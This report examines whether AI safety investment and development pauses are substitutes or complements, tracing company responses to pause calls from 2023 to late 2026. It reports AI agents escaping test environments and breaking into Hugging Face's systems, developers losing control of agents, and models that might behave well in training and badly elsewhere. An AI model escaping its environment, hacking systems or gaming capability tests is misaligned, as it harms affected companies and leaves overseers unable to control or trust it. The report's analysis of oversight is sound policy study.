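# Safety Investment and Pausing AI Development: Substitutes or Complements?

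## What would make safety investment and a pause substitutes or complements?

Companies that build advanced AI systems devote part of their money, staff and computing power to making those systems safe. Since 2023, some researchers and campaigners have also called for a halt, or at least a slowdown, in the development of more capable systems. Some people think a company that tests its systems properly and releases them carefully doesn't need to stop. Others think careful work can't keep up with the present speed of development, so most of the spending achieves little unless development slows. And some worry that a halt without safety work would only postpone the danger.

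In economics, two measures are substitutes if more of one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. Suppose a government has already got AI companies to do strong safety work. That success gives it less reason to push for a pause if the two measures are substitutes, and more reason if they are complements.

### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment means the money, staff, computing power and management effort that go into making AI systems safe to build and release. It has several parts:

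- Alignment research, which tries to make an AI system act as its developers and users intend. Much of this work depends on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.
- Testing, including tests for dangerous abilities such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design a biological weapon.
- Security, both against people who would steal a model and against a model that might get out of its test environment.
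- Staged release, where a developer gives a few users restricted access first and widens it later.
- Incident response: working out why a system misbehaved, restricting or withdrawing it, and repairing it.

Safety investment is usually measured in computing power. A developer's chips can serve customers, build stronger models or do safety research, and Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that using a chip for safety research takes it away from one of the other two uses. His reference scenario gives safety 5 percent of computing power, but he also cites two much larger figures. In 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) over four years. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets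 to go to safety and ethical use.

Shares like these measure input, but risk depends on safety productivity, meaning how much a given amount of safety research lowers the risk from later models. Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured safety productivity in units of hazard (the chance of catastrophe per unit of time). Even the input is hard to measure. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, expects most research to mix safety and capability work, which a regulator could not easily separate. It suggests requiring companies to publish whatever they do with their safety allocation, so that they gain no private advantage from passing off capability research as safety.

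### What counts as a pause

A pause is a halt in training or deploying AI systems beyond a stated level of capability, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. A proposal has to specify the pause's scope, its length, who takes part and what ends it. The best-known proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks. It called for all key developers to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Developers and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter set a minimum length but no explicit test for ending the pause.

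In *Coordinated pausing*, published the same year, Alaga and Schuett instead propose a pause with no fixed length that depends on test results. It begins when a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far) fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Its developer then stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research. Other developers then do the same. Work resumes once the model passes a safety threshold, which they suggest could reasonably be higher than the one that triggered the pause. They leave open whether each developer, all developers together, an auditor or a regulator should judge if the model has passed.

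The scope of a pause can vary just as much. *AI breakout time*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lists several options. A pause could freeze each company at its current level, or let laggards catch up with the leader but go no further. It could forbid progress past some dangerous capability, or cap the number of chips any one organisation may hold.

The answer also depends heavily on what happens to the computing power that a pause frees, which short descriptions of a pause tend to omit. In the AI Futures Project's simplest version, companies may use it only to serve outside customers and must leave the rest idle. This rule is easy to enforce, but it leaves safety researchers with no computing power. Another version moves the freed chips into safety research, and Gan treats the two as separate rules. The AI Futures Project would prefer to include safety work where possible, but hesitates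 because safety work is hard to distinguish from capability work.

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, states explicitly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing does not mean halting training. But people use the term loosely. The AI Futures Project, for example, counts a temporary pause as the first of its four options for pacing. Semafor described the project's longer plan, *AI 2040*, as a temporary pause by the United States and China, while Axios' *First look* (2026) described it as a proposal to slow everything down and delay superintelligence until 2040.

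The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, calls the word "pacing" vague and proposes an if-then definition. Regulators would set a threshold for risky automated AI research and encourage any company that crossed it to move resources into safety work or into wider use of its existing models. Under that definition, safety investment can be part of pacing, so it is a little odd to ask whether one substitutes for the other.

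In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, doubts that a single pause is the right way to think about restraint. He would prefer restraint that applies again at each new level of capability, with achievable standards that developers must meet to continue.

The two categories also overlap in borderline cases. Staged release is both safety work and a short delay, though it still seems reasonable to count it as safety investment as long as training of the next model continues. In a conditional commitment, a developer promises to hold back training or release if a stated danger appears before stated safeguards exist, which combines a safety programme with a possible pause.

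### The economist's test

*Supermodularity*, Yildiz's lecture notes for an MIT course on game theory, describes two activities as complements when doing one makes the other more profitable. For AI, the reduction in risk can be treated as the profit. Safety investment and a pause are then complements if an extra unit of safety effort would lower risk more with another year in the schedule than on the current schedule, and substitutes if it would lower risk less.

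Let V(s, T) be the value of safety effort s combined with time T. The slides *Supermodularity and Complementarity in Economics* give the condition for complements as a cross-partial derivative, ∂²V/∂s∂T, at or above zero. If it is negative, the two are substitutes. The order of differentiation doesn't matter for any reasonably smooth V, so "extra time makes safety work more valuable" and "safety work makes extra time more valuable" are the same claim. Someone who complains that safety budgets are wasted at the current speed therefore agrees on this point with someone who complains that a pause without safety research is wasted, though they may sound like opponents.

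The test also doesn't determine whether either measure is worth adopting. Two substitutes may both be well worth having, since each merely adds less once the other is in place, while two complements can both be too weak or too expensive to justify.

### Three questions that people run together

The technical question is whether time makes safety work more effective. Carlsmith's case for restraint starts from the observation that safety progress takes time, even if AI systems do most of the research. But the answer can change from year to year. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, but he thinks a pause makes sense now.

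Some benefits of a pause depend little on how much a developer spends on safety. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). If a year's delay lets hospitals and banks repair their software, they benefit whether or not the developer hires more alignment researchers. To that extent, safety investment and a pause are neither substitutes nor complements.

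The behavioural question is whether safety work makes developers less willing to pause. It could, because a developer with good safeguards sees less remaining danger and so less reason to stop. But safety work can also supply the reason to stop. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, developers pause only after a test finds something dangerous. They caution that developers may, deliberately or not, run the tests in a way that keeps their models below the danger threshold. Facts about how productive safety research is can't settle the behavioural question, because it depends on what developers choose to do.

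Safety investment and a pause become political substitutes when people advocate one in place of the other. Leahy and Gabe report meeting many investors, politicians and members of the AI safety community who would like progress towards human-level AI to stop but consider that infeasible, so they argue in public for something milder. The milder policy replaces a stop because these people expect to lose their audience if they ask for more, not because of anything about the technology. Advocacy for restraint can also displace safety work. Carlsmith objects to advocates who want AI safety researchers to give up technical work and put nearly all their effort into restraint. The AI Futures Project warns that its own favourite rule, a monthly cap on risk as judged by outside assessors, could crowd out blunter rules that companies would find harder to game if the cap were run badly.

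Safety investment and a pause can be complements technically but substitutes politically. An extra year might double what safety researchers achieve, while a generous safety budget might persuade legislators that the extra year is unnecessary.

### A worked example

Only the technical question lends itself to arithmetic. The following illustration is this report's own, and its numbers are invented; published models are a good deal richer. Let

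risk = 20% × exp(−σsT)

where risk is the chance that the first dangerous AI system causes a catastrophe, s is yearly safety effort, T is the number of years until that system arrives, and σ is safety productivity. A pause raises T. With no safety effort, or with no time, the risk stays at 20 percent. The formula also treats two years at effort 1 as equal to one year at effort 2, which is a strong assumption. The table shows what happens when safety effort doubles from 1 to 2.

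| Productivity σ | Years T | Risk at s = 1 | Risk at s = 2 | Cut in percentage points | Proportional cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 18.1% | 16.4% | 1.7 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 16.4% | 13.4% | 3.0 | 18% |
| 1 | 1 | 7.4% | 2.7% | 4.7 | 63% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.7% | 0.4% | 2.3 | 86% |

When safety research is weak (σ = 0.1), doubling safety effort cuts risk by 1.7 percentage points if one year remains and by 3.0 if two years remain. Safety investment and a pause are complements in this case because more time makes the extra effort more effective. When research is strong (σ = 1), the same doubling cuts risk by 4.7 points with one year left but only 2.3 with two. They are then substitutes, because the extra year already removes most of the risk that the extra effort would have removed.

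The turning point follows from the derivative. Taking value as the fall in risk, the cross-partial is

∂²V/∂s∂T = 20% × σ × exp(−σsT) × (1 − σsT)

and everything in front of the last bracket is positive. So the sign changes where σsT = 1. At that point the risk has fallen to 20%/e, about 7.4 percent. In other words, effort and time are complements until together they have removed about 63 percent of the original risk, and substitutes from then on. Optimists about safety research should therefore lean towards substitutes, and pessimists towards complements. The pessimists' complements are not much comfort: with σ = 0.1, doubling both effort and time still leaves a risk of 13.4 percent.

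The last column shows the opposite pattern. Measured as a proportional cut in risk, the doubling achieves more with two years than with one in both cases. This holds everywhere in the example, because the logarithm of risk falls by σsT, whose cross-partial, σ, is positive. Chambers and Echenique explain that the result can change in this way because the formal property behind complementarity is cardinal, so it depends on the scale of measurement as well as on the ranking of outcomes. Percentage points seem the better scale for choosing policy, because cutting risk from 18 to 16 percent prevents as much expected harm as cutting it from 4 to 2. But a researcher who says that time makes her methods work better may well be thinking in proportions, and she can be right even where safety investment and a pause are substitutes in percentage points.

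The example leaves out any risk already present during the delay. Gan separates state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, from step hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger one. A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. If existing systems add a flat 1 percentage point of risk a year, the value of an extra year falls by the same amount at every level of safety effort. This does not change whether safety investment and a pause are complements, but it can change whether the extra year is worthwhile. With σ = 1 and s = 2, a third year would remove only 0.3 points of risk while adding 1. If safety work also makes existing systems less dangerous, more of it reduces the risk added by waiting, which pushes the two back towards being complements.

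The model also leaves out rivals, which may matter more. T is the time until anyone builds a dangerous system, so a developer that pauses alone may barely change it. Suppose the leader works at safety effort 2 and would build such a system in one year. If it pauses, a rival working at safety effort 1 builds one in two years. The product sT is 2 either way, so the pause doesn't help. If the rival needs only 18 months, the product falls to 1.5 and the pause makes things worse. This assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader's safety research. Carlsmith notes that a developer that stops competing can keep publishing such research, and if the rival uses it, that would offset some of the loss.

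## How have AI companies answered calls for a pause?

In 2023 the leading AI companies answered a call for a six-month pause by describing their safety work, and none agreed to stop. By September 2026 the heads of four of the largest developers had said publicly that the industry should slow down but not halt. Critics doubted that they would follow through.

### The six-month letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute saw its proposed pause as a way to get more safety work done. Besides shared safety protocols, it wanted companies to redirect research towards making existing systems safer and easier to interpret, and governments to fund technical safety research. It also quoted a recent OpenAI statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. The institute replied that this point had come, and that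 governments should impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly.

By early May 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter had more than 27,000 signatures. Elon Musk signed, as did the head of Stability AI and three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not appear on the institute's list of prominent signatories. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the institute guessed that the companies would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. It conceded that the regulation it wanted would take longer than six months, but hoped the pause would help build the political will for it.

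Two weeks after the date on the letter, OpenAI published *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), a general statement that did not mention the letter. The company said it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training and before public release, and that later systems might need longer. It argued that safety and capability should advance together because its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. It also argued that some risks become visible only once people use a system.

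OpenAI had delayed releasing a finished model, whereas the letter asked companies to stop training stronger ones. A company can delay a release while it prepares its next training run.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded directly to the letter at an MIT event in mid-April. He agreed with parts of its thrust but said it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Business Today, 2023). He pointed again to the six months of work on GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, he also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time", and complained that the letter ignored safety problems in what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4.

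If Altman's account was right, a six-month pause might have disrupted OpenAI's work rather little that spring. But OpenAI had set its own schedule and could change it at any time. The schedule therefore gave rivals no assurance and did nothing about the competitive pressure that worried the institute.

The plainest case for safety work in place of a pause came from two well-known researchers, Andrew Ng, who had helped launch Google's AI research group Google Brain, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, the transcript of a public conversation from April 2023, Ng says that "doubling down on AI safety" seems more constructive to him than a blanket pause, and LeCun agrees. They gave several reasons:

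- Better models would help people in education and health care, so delay has a cost.
- Competing companies and countries wouldn't comply, and Ng thought a pause imposed by law would be even worse.
- Governments should regulate products and leave research alone. LeCun argued that stopping research would reduce the knowledge needed to make the technology safer.
- Human-level AI was decades away. LeCun compared work on its safety to designing seatbelts before anyone had built a car.

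The last reason is hard to reconcile with Ng's offer, because if nobody can yet design the seatbelts, extra money for designing them won't achieve much either. Ng seems to have had more immediate problems in mind, since his example of progress was that newer models produced less toxic text. On that reading, he and the institute wanted safety work on different dangers, and his offer wouldn't have met the institute's main concern even if every company had accepted it.

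An audience member asked what would make a pause a good idea. LeCun answered that if a small trial of a product revealed real harm, its developer should stop deploying it, though this would be no reason to ban AI research. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. A rule that covers only products would not have applied, because there was no product yet to withdraw.

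ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to 'Pause' on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023) reports that Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, also opposed the pause. Even Musk told an audience in Paris in June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to put his view on record, according to Fortune (2023). He launched his own AI company, xAI, the following month.

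Industry leaders were much more willing to sign a warning that contained no specific demands on them. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did many others who had not signed the pause letter. Altman had found the pause letter lacking in nuance, but Fortune (2023) observed that the new statement had hardly more.

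### The promises of July 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test new systems before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect unreleased models from theft. They also promised to share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The Future of Life Institute had already called for some of these measures, but the companies did not promise to limit how quickly or how far they would develop their models.

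The companies were not refusing a pause, because the White House had not asked for one. Still, the public got a set of safety practices without any restraint on development.

OpenAI made its pledge of 20 percent of its computing power the same month. The company assigned the work to a new Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI thought superintelligence might arrive within the decade, so it proposed to finish the safety research in time. The proposal included no plan to hold back development if the research ran late.

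The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's supply grew tenfold over the four years, the pledged 20 percent would be 2 percent of the total.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing people familiar with the team, that its allocation never came close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. These accounts came from former staff and unnamed sources, and OpenAI published no figures that could confirm or refute them. If they are right, OpenAI largely failed to keep the best-known promise of safety investment from this period, and outsiders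 found out only after the team had broken up.

### 2025: a call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a second statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Unlike the 2023 letter, it set conditions for ending the halt rather than a fixed length.

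None of the heads of the leading American developers signed. That same month, OpenAI announced that it wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. Such a system would be a large step towards recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI.

OpenAI did leave some room for restraint. In its November 2025 post *AI progress and recommendations*, it suggested that safety research could inform a decision about whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. Safety research might thus one day justify a slowdown, a shift from the 2023 position. The statement's signatories instead wanted development put on hold until the research was done.

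### Summer 2026: asking for the means to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic called for the option to pause. A few days later Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI projects and slow them when necessary, so that safety and society's defences could keep pace. The Decoder found this hard to reconcile with the rest of their post, which still listed an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's three main goals. They had softened that goal, though, and now expected AI systems to do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028, alongside its human staff.

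Employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an appeal in July called *Pacing the Frontier*. The 1,178 signatories asked the United States government to support international work on mechanisms that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the appeal, according to Inc. Russia, which drew on TechCrunch's reporting.

The employees asked for the means to slow down later, so a company could endorse their appeal without changing its immediate plans. The request still mattered, because a developer that later wants to stop can't do much if nobody has worked out how to verify that other developers have stopped too.

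Altman thought the main difficulty was how to slow AI. On a podcast that summer, he said that any method had to avoid letting the largest developers use regulation to shut out competitors, and had to avoid looking like collusion among them. TechCrunch cited the attack on Hugging Face as one reason he was newly open to a slowdown. OpenAI still opposed direct government regulation of AI models and preferred that independent industry bodies check developers' safety.

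In a July essay, Demis Hassabis, chairman of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would test frontier models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe, according to Business Standard. Under his plan, a slowdown would come only after testing and would depend on the results, whereas Ng had offered safety work as a reason not to slow down. Musk suggested that competitors should review one another's models before release.

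### September 2026: the replies to Amodei

On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later, and that Altman agreed by lunchtime that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening, Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Berkowitz says Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the 2023 pause letter.

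The companies made different commitments in their replies, and some committed to nothing specific. Altman accepted Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with employee-like access to an AI company. Hassabis linked the essay to his standards body. Musk returned to his idea of peer review. These are all forms of safety investment, and none of them slows development by itself. If an evaluator finds a problem, someone still needs the authority to hold back the model.

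Altman went further in a series of posts a few days later. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes him: "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'." He expected progress to remain rapid, but accepted that safety measures would make it slower than it could be, and thought the slowdown was worth it despite competition.

As an example, Altman said that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that a training run will be safe, before a large run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that it expects to make a model much more capable. He explained that the companies' older safety policies focused on releasing finished models, whereas the new dangers arise while companies are still training and testing them.

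A safety case of this kind involves both safety investment and restraint, because writing it takes staff time and the run should wait if the argument fails. The amount of restraint depends on who judges the argument and how often they reject it. As Altman describes it, OpenAI formulates the case itself.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed "deliberate pacing". Others thought the companies were still offering too little. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills (2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*) that he didn't believe companies could safely scale up AI. He wanted the leading companies to stop using their computing power to improve models, which would force a slowdown whether or not their evaluators found anything.

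### Trump and China

President Trump rejected a slowdown. Mills reports that Trump promised not to stifle or slow the technology and posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Mills and others who expect AI to turn out safely argue that legal liability gives companies an incentive to make their products safe. This is close to the position that safety investment makes a pause unnecessary, except that the pressure to invest would come from the courts. The liability argument is less convincing for a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

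According to Berkowitz, there was no equivalent in China to the American companies' change of heart. David Sacks, a former Trump official, and other Silicon Valley figures argued that a slowdown would let adversaries without such scruples catch up. Amodei had already accepted part of this argument, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries before projects associated with the Chinese government pull ahead. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute said that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Under Amodei's argument, the safe length of a pause depends on an estimate of the lead, which people will dispute.

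### Are the companies acting strategically?

Sacks also suspected regulatory capture, in which established companies shape regulation to suit themselves, often by making it harder for smaller rivals to compete. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start pacing themselves before any law required it. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal would prove to be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or "an election-season psyop".

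The suspicion that commercial interests influenced the companies' safety arguments had some basis. After the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out with open weights, which anyone could download and run, OpenAI's head of strategic foresight, Dean Ball, said that such models could undermine the leading laboratories' business. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports that this made it harder to separate the companies' safety arguments from their commercial interests. Altman himself has said that some people may be using real risks, knowingly or not, to argue for letting only a few control the technology.

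Altman answered the dare by saying that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before they began. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that by early December OpenAI was allowing at least some form of embedded evaluators, and Anthropic had taken further steps on its own. These steps partly answer Sacks, since neither company waited for a law, but they can't show that a later law wouldn't favour them.

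Whether AI regulation would favor the largest companies depends mainly on where the law sets its threshold. A limit on models beyond today's frontier would restrict those companies first, because nobody else is close to building one. Requiring expensive testing for much weaker models would mostly burden smaller companies and developers of open models. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore much stronger against some proposals than others, and someone who believes it could still support a limit that applies only to models beyond today's frontier.

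The timing also drew suspicion, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. Mills notes that they were aiming for valuations in the trillions of dollars, which puts pressure on them to keep offering better models. She cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the industry will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, which the companies will need to earn back. A promise of restraint just before a listing could help them if it reassured the public and kept stricter regulation away. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. At the time, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

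OpenAI's conduct does not fit this theory well. In an interview released on the day of Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That delayed the listing that the promise was supposed to help. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. Anthropic therefore had a motive to look responsible, but a sincere company planning to list would have had the same motive, so the listing is weak evidence of what Amodei believed.

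A more practical complaint was that the leaders had endorsed a slower pace without giving up anything definite. None of the four statements of 12 September, as Berkowitz reports them, named a model that its company would delay. However, according to Business Standard, OpenAI had said that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. That delay came before Altman's reply to Amodei, and was a response to the July attack and to signs that the model would be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI did not promise any further delay on 12 September.

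By the week of Anthropic's listing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released newer models. These releases are consistent with Altman's promise, since he had said that progress would stay rapid. But they show how hard it would be to catch a company breaking a promise to pace itself, because outsiders can't tell when a model would have come out without the promise.

### California's case against OpenAI

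When a company offers safety work in place of restraint, the value of the offer depends on the quality of that work. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, claiming that its assurances about its safety work were false. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly told the public it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while it broke its internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The state says that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. It also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

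In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California blames a company culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. He listed what OpenAI had done since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

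No court had ruled on these allegations when the state filed its complaint, but OpenAI's reply doesn't contradict the central one, which concerns what the company told people before the attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI had itself called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to spend significantly more on intervening when models misbehave. If the state proves its case, that would cast doubt on OpenAI's 2023 answer to the pause letter, which relied on the company's own description of its safety work and which outsiders had little way to check.

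Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had filed a similar suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same California unfair competition law, as the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) sets out.

### OpenAI's proposal of November 2026

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on AI capability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they propose two principles for shared industry standards. The first is to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, with limits that could rise over time. The second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

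The second principle makes further development conditional on safety work. The first is more surprising, coming from OpenAI. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. If so, success in alignment research would not remove the need for restraint. But the limits would loosen as confidence in safety methods grew and as people became more capable, so safety work would still shorten the wait. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* quotes Altman as saying that this was not a natural position for him to be excited about.

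Any such limit needs a measure of capability. OpenAI proposes perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th word of a passage N words long, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower is better, so a limit on capability would be a floor below which perplexity may not fall. (Real models predict fragments of words, but the idea is the same.)

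Pachocki has acknowledged two weaknesses of perplexity as a measure, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. Laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values, and perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness looks serious for a safety limit, because a company could respect the perplexity floor while making its models much more capable by other means. OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures over time, but outsiders can't verify them because OpenAI calculates them with internal code.

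The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories were following comparable standards. The Future of Life Institute described a similar problem in 2023 and suggested a similar remedy, a commitment that binds every leading developer.

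In a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This seems a fair criticism of the first principle as it stands, because OpenAI names no level at which AI would be too far ahead of people and expects the limit to rise. It is less fair to the second principle, under which a developer that couldn't show adequate safeguards would have to stop at the threshold, provided that someone other than the developer decided what counts as adequate.

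## Why might safety investment make a pause unnecessary?

Most of the arguments against a halt predate AI companies' current support for pacing. In September 2023, researchers and forecasters debated a pause on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to Astral Codex Ten's October 2023 summary, *Pause For Thought*, everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a pause was possible and whether it would make things better or worse.

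### Careful building could make the risk very small

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks people can make the risks of AI very small with the right choices, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. Whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack depends on its developer's safeguards and tests. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what happens inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back "when something looks wrong".

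He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He still wants development to slow down, so he is not proposing that developers spend on safety and continue at full speed instead of pausing.

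Only his belief that developers can build AI safely bears on whether safety work makes a pause unnecessary. That belief combines two claims: careful work lowers the risk, and the careful work developers can do now lowers it enough. The first claim is easy to accept, but it would hold even if safeguards only cut a 20 percent risk to 10 percent, which would leave plenty of reason to stop. Critics of the essay object that he asserts the second claim without showing it, and doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out in time if he were wrong.

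Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, offered a technical reason for optimism. Developers can read and change everything inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a child's brain. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the network's internal connections to improve its performance. Belrose thought this process would almost surely weaken any secret plan to harm people, because such a plan doesn't improve the model's scores. Commenters replied that a model might behave well in training and badly elsewhere, and that researchers had no reliable way to tell such a model from a safe one. Belrose expected good behaviour to carry over to new situations.

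Her main example was GPT-4, and she found it hard to imagine how that model could be substantially better aligned, but that judgement is now dated. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that good behaviour in ordinary conversation is a poor guide to what agents do in a long technical task, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI's agents had hidden goals. In September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

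Aviation offers a more practical model of careful building. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed that outside assessors test frontier models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. A government could then block or reverse a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft without stopping aviation. Amodei allowed that the most powerful systems might come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, and that governments might then need harsher measures.

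The comparison has the same weakness as LeCun's rule for harmful products, because the July attack came before any release that a regulator could have blocked. Amodei's November proposals go further by including risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A company that can't meet a threshold would have to wait, as it would under a conditional commitment, so building carefully on these terms doesn't rule out a pause.

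Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks that even this is far too little. He compares the industry to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who has to stop because slowing to 50 isn't enough. The metaphor works only if the driver couldn't see the edge in time at 50 either. If safety tests reliably warn of danger early enough, developers who have slowed down can stop when they need to. Häggström and Amodei therefore seem to disagree mainly about how much warning the tests will give, and spending more on tests might improve that warning.

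In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) make the weaker claim that some policies would reduce risk without meaningfully affecting innovation. They want governments to avoid overregulation for now while building the ability to regulate competently later. This seems sensible, but the existence of safety measures that barely affect innovation doesn't show that those measures are sufficient.

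### Safety researchers need strong models to study

Nobody gets a complex system right on the first attempt, so researchers have to watch a model misbehave, choose a correction and see whether it works. Belrose argued that a pause would break this feedback loop by limiting researchers to models no stronger than those that existed when the pause began.

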